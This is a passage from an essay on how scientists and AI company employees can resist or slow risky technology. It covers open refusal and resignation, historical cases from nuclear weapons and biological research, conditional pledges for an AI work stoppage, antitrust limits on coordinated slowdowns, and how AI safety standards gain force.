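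MIRI gave up little commercial value when it changed strategy, so the change showed its sincerity mainly to people who knew how much it had cared about the research. A warning can also be less informative when it comes from a long-standing pessimist. People expected Yudkowsky to warn of danger, but Hubinger's statement surprised them because they expected him to defend his employer.

MIRI can ask for a complete halt without risking its products or its staff's shares. It has brought into public debate a position that most companies avoid. It is hard to say how much MIRI has changed policy, because the Hugging Face hack and faster AI progress would probably have alarmed politicians anyway.

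Publicising a danger can also attract people to the technology. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, by interesting many people in it and helping DeepMind get early funding. Altman was partly teasing him, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

### Resigning loudly or refusing tasks openly

After Coxon resigned, people worried about AI argued over whether other employees should do the same. Some proposed that employees stay but openly refuse any work they considered dangerous, even if they were fired for it. The company would then have to tolerate the refusal or fire someone for acting on conscience, and the firing might upset colleagues and attract more attention than a resignation. Until the company decided, the job would not go to someone less worried about AI.

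Critics replied that a rich company could move the person to a harmless post and wait for a better excuse to fire them. Most tasks are also hard to classify. An engineer who improves a model's memory may be making it more useful, more dangerous or both. Outsiders can verify a resignation more easily than they can tell whether an employee who stayed is still refusing. Some critics added that principled people who stay make the company look more respectable.

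Activists who oppose authoritarian governments have a similar debate. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) distinguishes "breaking" with an institution, for instance by resigning, from "binding", or trying to change it from inside. The article warns that a resigning official's replacement may be more obedient, but also says that people who move first can embolden others who had been hiding their doubts.

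For *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, Pinckney and Trilling (2025) took a random sample of periods of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens the institutions that keep it accountable. A pillar of support is an organisation that gives those in power something they need, such as money, skills, legitimacy or force. Just Security lists businesses, unions, churches and armies among the examples. Pinckney and Trilling recorded what resistance campaigns and four kinds of pillar did in each period.

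One of their two measures was whether a pillar shifted its loyalty towards democracy after campaigners tried to influence it. In the figures quoted from the full paper, this happened about 39% of the time when campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach, such as private talks and building relationships. When campaigners relied mainly on protest, pillars shifted less often than when there was no campaign.

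Pillars' own acts of non-cooperation, including strikes and refusals to carry out orders, succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 33% for their verbal protests. Verbal and physical protest, the methods that worked least well, made up 57% of the 293 tactics recorded.

These are correlations from a small number of cases. Campaigners may protest against institutions that have already refused to talk to them, which would make protest look less effective than it is. A union might strike only when it expects to win. Pinckney and Trilling also found that resistance to backsliding succeeded less often than resistance to outright autocracies, so success rates can differ widely even between two kinds of government.

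Companies differ even more because they can hire replacements from a national or global market, while a government can't easily replace its soldiers or judges that way. Companies can also legally fire most employees who refuse to work, and a rival may continue the project anyway. A campaign against backsliding usually defends elections and courts that already exist, but employees have no established limit on AI development to defend.

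Quitting loudly and refusing openly don't fit the study's categories neatly either. Campaigners did the quiet outreach, usually from outside the institution, so the 39% doesn't measure how often employees can persuade their own colleagues. The non-cooperation was by institutions, whereas if one engineer refuses a task, the company can give it to someone else. A single resignation is also a form of non-cooperation, but it withdraws so little labour that it works mainly as verbal protest.

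The study therefore gives some support to open refusal, but only by people whose work the company can't quickly replace. In a small example from 2018, nine Google software engineers refused to build an "air gap", which would have physically separated some customers' data from everyone else's, because Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that the engineers were influential and that Google postponed the work after hearing their objections. Google later built such a system and sold it to the US government.

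Only a few people at a company have that much leverage. One researcher who joined OpenAI determined not to work on making its models more capable has said that this was possible partly because of an easy-going manager and an existing reputation. A junior employee whom managers could ignore may achieve more by resigning publicly, especially if colleagues will confirm what the employee reveals. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. She encouraged people who stayed to ask how to use their leverage, which would be greater if they refused together.

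### Niels Bohr's private warning

Technologists can also advise governments in private. The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the American and British project to build an atomic bomb. He expected an arms race with the Soviet Union, so he wanted President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, while there was still a chance of agreeing on international control.

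Bohr's friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge, took his ideas to Roosevelt, and sympathetic British officials arranged for Bohr to meet Churchill in May 1944. Churchill spent much of the half-hour meeting arguing with his science adviser and dismissed Bohr's concerns. Roosevelt talked with Bohr for more than an hour in August and seemed to agree with him.

In September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a private agreement at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, so the secrecy Churchill was protecting had largely failed.

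The signed agreement is strong evidence that Bohr did not persuade the two leaders. His ideas had more effect on Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1946 Oppenheimer helped write an American plan for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the version the United States presented to the United Nations.

Bohr helped the scientists at Los Alamos, so he was not an abstainer. His fame and his place in the project got him the meetings, and he would have found both harder to use if he had refused to take part. Churchill still didn't trust him. Bohr also couldn't apply pressure by withdrawing his help, because the project would go on without him, and he was too loyal to threaten to go public.

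### Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the bomb project after learning late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own effort. He had joined because he was afraid that Germany would build a bomb first. He asked to go home to Britain, but American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. They had little evidence, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told them only that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He didn't publish a full account until 1985, in an essay called *Leaving the Bomb Project*.

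His departure therefore warned nobody and had no visible effect on the bomb. He became influential later, when he was working on the medical uses of radiation. After an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, he worked out from published fallout measurements that the bomb had released much more radioactivity than officials had implied. He didn't need secret information to do this, so it hardly mattered that his inside knowledge was old.

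In 1955 Rotblat helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell launch a manifesto against nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had signed just before he died. The manifesto led to a meeting of 22 scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. For the next 16 years Rotblat ran the organisation that grew out of that meeting. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended its meetings as individuals and talked in private, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments.

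Rotblat's refusal may have helped both sides trust him, but the conferences depended on people who had not refused weapons work. Several American participants advised presidents, and some Soviet scientists could reach their country's leaders. Without them, the conferences would have had far less access to either government.

At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. Their idea influenced an official proposal later that year, when Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept a few of the stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, which avoided the problem, and it didn't include the stations.

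The evidence is better for missile defence. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists, at Pugwash and in a related study group, helped persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still found this idea absurd in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. The high cost of missile defence and the progress of the American system also gave the Soviet government reasons to sign. The Nobel committee awarded Rotblat and Pugwash the 1995 Peace Prize for decades of effort, and did not try to separate these causes.

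### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson never worked on making biological weapons, but he had access to secret information about them as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons, he asked why the United States wanted them and was told that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. He thought the United States should not develop them for that very reason, since it already had nuclear weapons and a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly help countries without nuclear weapons.

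Meselson used public pressure as well as private advice. In 1967 he and other scientists delivered a petition with about 5,000 signatures to the White House, asking for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. Two years later Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson sent him papers on the subject while the government was reviewing its policy.

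On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. The US military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning the weapons.

Meselson has a stronger claim to influence than Bohr or Rotblat, because surviving documents show what he told officials and the government then did what he recommended. But he was one of several influences. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, gives a large part to the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who pressed for the review. A nerve gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, which made Congress suspicious of the whole programme. Nixon's scientific advisers also recommended giving up biological weapons, and many officials thought them unreliable and unnecessary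 for a country with nuclear weapons. Without Meselson, Nixon might well have made the same decision, perhaps later or with more exceptions.

He also asked the government to give up relatively little, since Nixon's generals did not expect to need the weapon. Bohr had wanted Churchill and Roosevelt to reveal their most valuable secret in the middle of a war. AI companies and governments currently see frontier AI as immensely valuable, so someone advising them to stop is closer to Bohr's position.

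The American decision did not stop the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention. The convention had no inspectors to detect violations. When anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Meselson at first found the official explanation of contaminated meat plausible. He later led a team that investigated in Russia and showed in 1994 that the anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory.

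## Refusing together through moratoria and conditional pledges

A company can replace one engineer who refuses a task, but it would struggle to replace half of its researchers at once. Employees who would refuse if enough colleagues joined them may never do so, because each is waiting for the others.

### Why willing people fail to act together

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks. Strikes are one of his examples. Striking almost alone is very risky, so he expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers.

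He then imagines 100 people in a square who might riot, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, somebody would still break a window, but nobody would join in. Granovetter says newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

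He concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. If an AI company's staff never protest, they may be content, or the company may just lack the person with threshold 1.

If a share r of the group has acted, everyone with a threshold of r or less will act next. This brings the share who have acted to F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Suppose 100 people's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Under this rule, 4 people end up acting if the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds vary) is 12, and all 100 do if it is 13.

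Real people don't follow fixed thresholds this strictly, which may help. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In Granovetter's second crowd, the riot would restart if just one person impulsively joined too early.

A more dependable fix is a conditional pledge, a promise to stop that binds only if a stated number of others make it too. Suppose the second crowd is considering a strike, and an organiser offers a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures. Fifty people are willing to strike if 49 others do, so each of them can safely sign. Once they are on strike, the person with threshold 50 joins them, then the person with threshold 51, until all 100 are on strike.

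In this crowd, though, the pledge stalls at 49 signatures if one of the 50 never hears about it. In the bell-curve group with a standard deviation of 12, only 4 members would strike without a pledge, but about 98 would sign one that took effect at 50, so it would still take effect if dozens of them never heard about it. A pledge therefore helps most in a group where many people are moderately willing but few will go first.

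Signatories also have to trust each other to keep the pledge. If five of the 50 broke it, those who had agreed to refuse only if the most others did would have reason to go back to work, and their return could lead others to do the same.

### A conditional work stoppage at frontier AI companies

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a conditional pledge for AI. Researchers would promise to stop making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer made the same promise. The paper leaves both numbers open and suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A survey would come first, to find out whether employees would sign any version of the pledge.

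Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. They would sign with their real names, but a website would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. In the meantime, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company.

Requiring N signatures at every company reassures people that their employer's rivals will slow down too, but it lets the least willing workforce block the pledge. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 21%. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise this to 33%, but Western researchers might then worry about giving China the lead. One commenter on the proposal thought the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that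 a year-long pause would need staff from xAI to join. A shorter pause might not need all of those developers.

The proposer expects the published tallies to have some influence even if the pledge never takes effect, because the signatories would have offered to make a sacrifice. That is only partly true, since someone who signs in secret and expects the total to stay far below N risks little. The offer becomes more convincing as the total approaches N and signatories have to prepare to walk out.

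Nobody has solved verification. The website would have to confirm that each signatory works for a particular company without alerting that company, and the proposer doubts that anyone can check a work email address without some risk. A leak could expose hundreds of people who had not yet refused to do anything. Once a stoppage began, outsiders would also struggle to tell whether employees who stayed to do safety research were making the models more capable.

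Signatories could lose their jobs, and some have no savings to live on while they look for new work. About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Those on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and Chinese researchers might have to contend with their government as well as their employer. The commenter also suggested that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would barely slow it. The proposer replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that there may not be much time left in which a walkout could have a major effect.

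Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, written in late 2026, is more optimistic about the personal risk. American law protects "concerted activity", which can involve as few as two employees organising over their working conditions. A company cannot legally fire them for planning demands together or for striking over those conditions, though it may hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterwards. The danger that AI will kill everyone does not count as a working condition, because it threatens employees no more than other people. But the size of a safety team or AI that automates researchers' jobs might count.

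Employees may strike over other dangers, but without this protection. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that this loss is small because a company would hesitate to fire a dozen researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each. That is plausible for those researchers, but a junior engineer on a visa needs legal protection much more.

Google DeepMind's staff in London are already organising, mainly because they object to Israeli and American military use of Google's technology. In a 2026 vote of the Communication Workers Union's members there, 98% supported seeking recognition. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, DeepMind employees were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported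 in December that a formal union election covering 1,200 people was approaching. The organisers want employees to have the right to refuse certain projects for ethical reasons. Such a right would protect the person who refuses, but Google could still give the project to a colleague, so it could work around individual refusals more easily than a research strike.

### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

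Executives could make a conditional pledge on behalf of a whole company. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The group wanted every chief executive to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other lab did the same (SFist, 2026). Such a promise would cover far more people and chips than an employees' pledge, but it might be illegal.

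The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, without examining their effects. In other cases, judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. If they saw a joint slowdown as merely a limit on output, the companies' concern for safety would probably not make it legal. Courts would be much more likely to allow an agreement to fund safety research together while each company set its own timetable.

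The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it said, low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court ruled that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said they must slow down together because competition is making them reckless.

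Within a week of Amodei's essay in September 2026 and his rivals' messages of support, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) and Google. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. They would still have to show that the public essay and the supportive replies amounted to an agreement.

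*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported that some American specialists in competition law also feared a collective slowdown would be an illegal arrangement. The companies had the same worry, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in an article in The Irish Times.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, said the companies could cooperate on safety without one. Amodei and Altman may both be right, since Altman was talking about shared safety work and Amodei also wanted to coordinate the pace of development. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption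 to allow a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

They had some sympathisers in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt to change the law. But Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thought regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for the leading companies to keep out competitors.

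Antitrust officials have been more willing to let companies share information about dangers. In 2014 the government said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful template for sharing news of incidents and flaws in AI models, but a less useful one for agreements on when to release a model or how fast to improve it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Official guidance could reassure companies about what the government would do, but it could not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

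In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many thought guidance would help. One thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all. Another noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for harmful agreements.

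Competitors can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology. A blanket antitrust exemption for talks about AI safety could protect a similar agreement.

Employees have more freedom, because American law generally exempts genuine labour organising from antitrust rules. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* imagines OpenAI's management asking for a new design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. Organised employees at both companies could agree not to build it. Astral Codex Ten admits that this may be borderline legal, especially if executives had quietly arranged it. The exemption also depends on who is refusing. When self-employed defence lawyers in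 Washington stopped taking court-appointed cases to get higher fees, the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they had broken antitrust law.

Antitrust law therefore leaves AI companies free to stop on their own, share warnings and lobby for regulation, but makes it legally risky for them to promise each other to slow down. If a government ordered every company to slow down, most of that legal risk would disappear.

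### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Biologists have more experience than AI companies with moratoria, which are agreed halts to a defined line of work for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The most famous one began with an experiment that Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning in 1971. He intended to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist who worked on tumour viruses, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

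By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Scientists who heard about their results at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and it turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that called for a voluntary halt. Cohen, Boyer and James Watson signed it, so the people asking others to stop included some of those with the most to gain from continuing.

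The halt was narrow, and most of molecular biology carried on as before. The signatories asked scientists not to give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. They also asked scientists not to join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. They urged caution about inserting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask anyone to stop.

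Dozens of laboratories could probably have defected, because the techniques were fairly simple and the materials were spreading. Cohen had some leverage over them, since he supplied the plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that many wanted to use. He asked recipients not to use it for certain dangerous combinations. Most of the laboratories also depended on a few public funders, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States and the Medical Research Council in Britain.

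Historians have found no clear case of anyone breaking the halt. A biologist who broke it would mainly have hoped to publish first, but publishing would have revealed the violation. Waiting was also fairly easy, because Berg's group had proposed an international meeting for early 1975, when scientists could decide what to do next.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California that February. Some, including Watson, now thought the restrictions unnecessary. Lawyers warned the participants that they might be liable if someone in a laboratory fell ill. By the end of the meeting, most participants had agreed to resume the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. They would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside. They would still not attempt a few of the most dangerous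 experiments.

The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow them or risk losing their funding, but private companies could choose whether to comply. After Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH took away some of his funding.

The halt delayed the listed experiments by about seven months and led to rules that shaped the field for years. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s. Critics have complained that the Asilomar scientists focused on laboratory accidents and largely ignored biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The scientists also left almost everyone else out of their discussions. In the summer of 1976 the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts,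 wanted a say and stopped riskier recombinant DNA research in the city for several months.

The timing helped Berg's group. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. A halt would have been harder to arrange if investors had already been waiting for products.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a resulting child could pass the changes on. It became much easier after scientists described the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. In March 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, joined Berg and others in strongly discouraging any attempt at making a baby with an edited genome. In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that going ahead would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society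 broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

The call for a moratorium covered only starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so researchers could keep editing embryos in the laboratory. That research could make it easier to start such a pregnancy, and anyone with access to a fertility clinic and a competent molecular biologist could then consider doing so.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Safer ways of preventing infection already existed, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none had alerted the public. A third child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

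He could defect because he needed only a small team and could work in secret. But he wanted recognition and had prepared publicity for the births. A clinic that wanted only to please its paying customers could keep its work secret for much longer.

In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. Each country would promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide openly whether to permit it. Doudna did not sign, and governments did not adopt the plan.

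Most of the restraint comes from national rules instead. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of this procedure. These rules can deter clinics, but people who want the procedure can look for a country without them.

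In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a 10-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. That year two start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, openly wanted to edit embryos. A third, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether it could do so safely, and said it would not proceed unless it could. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman and that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The gene-therapy organisations wanted to protect treatments that do not affect future generations, so their members would lose little from a ban and might avoid another scandal, whereas the start-ups would lose the product they were founded to sell.

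The informal halt did not stop He Jiankui, the scientist most willing to ignore it, but his announcement did not start a rush of imitators. The halt therefore probably had some influence, though the technical risks also discouraged people.

### Mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins use "left-handed" building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it, though it could still feed on nutrients that have no handedness. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

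In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these dangers in *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. Some had worked towards making mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been part of one such project, which the US National Science Foundation funded in 2019, and she gave up the work after considering the risks. She and her co-authors said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for the work.

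They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror-image molecules, which are not alive and may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists disagree about how much of this work is safe. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has built large mirror-image enzymes, thinks mirror organisms are a distant prospect and has warned against restricting research on the molecules too broadly. Ribosomes make proteins, and a mirror ribosome would be especially hard to classify because chemists could use it to make drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer.

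Nobody can defect completely yet, because scientists are probably at least a decade from being able to build a mirror bacterium. They would have to make and combine many mirror parts, which would be expensive and leave a trail of publications and orders for unusual chemicals. For now, a laboratory could defect only by developing some of the parts.

So far there have been discussions but no formal rules. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to debate which lines of research should be off limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The proposer of the AI work stoppage was inspired by what they called the mirror-life moratorium, though that moratorium is closer to a shared refusal than a formal agreement. The refusal may already have influenced the field, since Adamala and others have stopped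 and funders have good reason to turn down anyone who wants to replace them. Its real test would come if a mirror cell were only a year or two from completion.

### How frontier AI differs

The table's entries are rough judgements, and those for recombinant DNA describe the situation in 1974.

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | Dozens of laboratories | Many clinics and laboratories | None yet | About seven companies, with others close behind |
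| Profit forgone | Little | Possibly large, where the law allows sales | Little from whole organisms | Enormous |
| Distance from completion | Experiments already possible | Already done, but not safely | At least a decade | Powerful models on sale; distance to superintelligence disputed |
| Visibility of defection | High once published | Low until someone reveals a birth | Fairly high | Low during training, higher after release |
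| Control by funders | Strong | Strong over public research, weak over private clinics | Strong so far | Weak |

Profit and control by funders probably affect how easily a technology can be halted more than the number of capable actors does. If that number were decisive, frontier AI would be easier to halt than recombinant DNA was. Berg's colleagues, most of whom depended on public grants that could come with conditions, gave up a few experiments for seven months. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up the growth their investors are paying for, while both were planning to sell shares to the public. Genome editing suggests that a halt becomes harder to maintain as private money replaces public grants, since start-ups in that field can raise funds from people who disagree with the halt.

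How far a technology is from completion matters almost as much, because people can give up a plan more easily than an existing business. Adamala, for example, had no customers to lose. An AI moratorium might have a better chance if it left existing products on sale and covered only a step that companies had not yet taken, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. But companies may already be close to that step, and researchers who began automating their own work last year have far less time than the decade that mirror-life scientists probably have.

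Detecting a violation matters most when someone can punish it. The NIH could take away Cline's grants once it learned what he had done, but nobody has similar power over a frontier developer that secretly resumes training. Governments could gain such power, perhaps by making access to advanced chips conditional on obeying a halt, though only over companies that could not get their chips elsewhere.

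Organisers also need a plan for the end of a halt. When Berg's group asked scientists to stop, it proposed a meeting where they could agree on how to resume. Under the proposed AI work stoppage, researchers could go back after K months whether or not anyone had made the work safer. Unless a government or the companies had agreed on new rules by then, researchers would return to the same race.

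## Writing and checking standards for a technology one does not make

People who refuse to build a technology can still help write the rules for those who do. The NIH guidelines replaced Berg's moratorium, and an AI moratorium would also need rules for what came after it. But even a well-written standard works only if someone with power over the makers requires it and someone checks whether they comply.

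### How a standard gains force

The safety frameworks that some American states now require of AI companies began partly as a proposal from a small non-profit, ARC Evals, now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In September 2023 it suggested that each developer state in advance which dangerous abilities its protections could handle, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and thanked ARC Evals for its help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own versions, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish one. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

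METR does not train frontier models, so it needed a company that does, Anthropic, to adopt a policy first. Without that policy, legislators would have had no working example to copy. The companies also kept an important part of the drafting, since each writes its own framework and decides how much danger to accept.

| Step | What outsiders can contribute | What only the makers have |
|---|---|---|
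| Drafting | Descriptions of the dangers, proposed tests, clear wording | Unpublished results, and experience of which measures work |
| Adoption by a company or standards body | Chairing, voting, public argument | The power to refuse to sign |
| A requirement from a law, buyer or insurer | Advice to legislators, or a refusal to buy or insure | A product that the buyer or government wants |
| Checking | Testing, reading records, publishing what they find | The systems, the records and the staff who understand them |

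Buyers and insurers can press companies to meet a standard that no law requires. In 1894 the electrical engineer William Merrill founded what became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire insurers. The laboratory made no equipment, but insurers and city inspectors came to expect its label, so manufacturers had to submit their products and meet its standards. A government that refused to buy untested AI models could put similar pressure on AI companies, but only on those that wanted its business.

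### Yoshua Bengio's two drafting jobs

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He has not joined a frontier developer, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Since then he has led the writing of two documents that governments use.

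After the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated mainly by 30 governments. A second edition followed in February 2026. Companies could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decided what went in. They still depended on the companies for much of the evidence about the newest models, because few outsiders can test a model before its release. The report was meant to summarise the science without recommending policies, so it gives governments a common account of the dangers but does not require companies to act on it.

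Bengio's work for the European Union had more legal force. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set broad duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models and left the details to a code of practice. In autumn 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultation. Bengio chaired the group working on technical ways to reduce the most serious risks.

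The final code appeared in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show they are obeying the Act. The others have to show it another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators of the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the code's safety chapter, companies with the most capable models must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. They must also protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Bengio had been warning about loss of control for years, and companies must now examine it before they sell a powerful model in Europe. But he can't take all the credit, because the AI Act already mentioned problems of control, and several other experts wrote the chapter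 with him. If he had turned the job down, the AI Office would probably have appointed someone less famous with similar views.

The drafters also dropped or softened several provisions. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research as separate risks, but the final code does not require every signatory to assess either as a separate category. The final code requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, but a company can skip this if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. Companies need to publish summaries of their safety reports only when that would help to assess or reduce the risks.

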